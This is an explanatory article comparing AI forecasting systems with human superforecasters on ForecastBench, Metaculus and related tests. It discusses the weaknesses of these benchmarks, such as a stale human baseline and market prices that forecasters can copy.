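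ForecastBench tests AI systems on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend in scores and predicted that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. In July, four months before that date, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi AI's leading system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, but the two were too close overall to tell apart.

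Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company, which sells superforecasters' services, cites the Good Judgment Project's evidence that teams beat individuals. AI systems have improved since that round, while the human baseline has stayed the same. The institute acknowledges that its statistical method for linking the different sets of questions becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

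Another problem is that forecasters see the market's price when they answer market questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* what someone would score by copying that price.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same kind of runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
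| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 50, and a perfect one would score 100. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. About half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the market had nearly settled them. The runs without a price lacked the research tools of the leading systems, but their scores are still a reason for caution about unprecedented events, for which there is often no informed market to copy.

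Metaculus compares AI systems with professionals who answer the same questions at about the same time, so the comparison doesn't rely on an old baseline. Wilson reports that in the latest Metaculus results, a team of the ten best AI systems almost matched ten professionals, trailing by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 systems trailed by 12.08. Adding weaker forecasters made the pool worse. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

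Combining methods depends heavily on conditional forecasts, which answer questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts he spoke to think the systems have improved but still trail top superforecasters.

Asking models to forecast by writing a story didn't help either. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, had models write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss an event as though it had already happened. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, on questions that resolved after 38 days on average.

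None of these tests measures skill on unprecedented events. Good Judgment notes that the institute's examples of market questions include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says there is less data on how AI forecasters handle long-range and truly strange events. In the same article, two of them put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. These forecasts are close, but both forecasters may be making the same mistake.

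Forecasts of AI progress are the closest thing to a test, and they have been poor. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Pooling the two groups' forecasts would not have helped, because both were too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute is also testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can change one thing in a saved game, replay it many times from that point, and count how often each outcome follows. In principle, they could check a 1% forecast against thousands of replays, which is impossible with real catastrophes. They would still have to show that skill at forecasting the game carries over to the real world.
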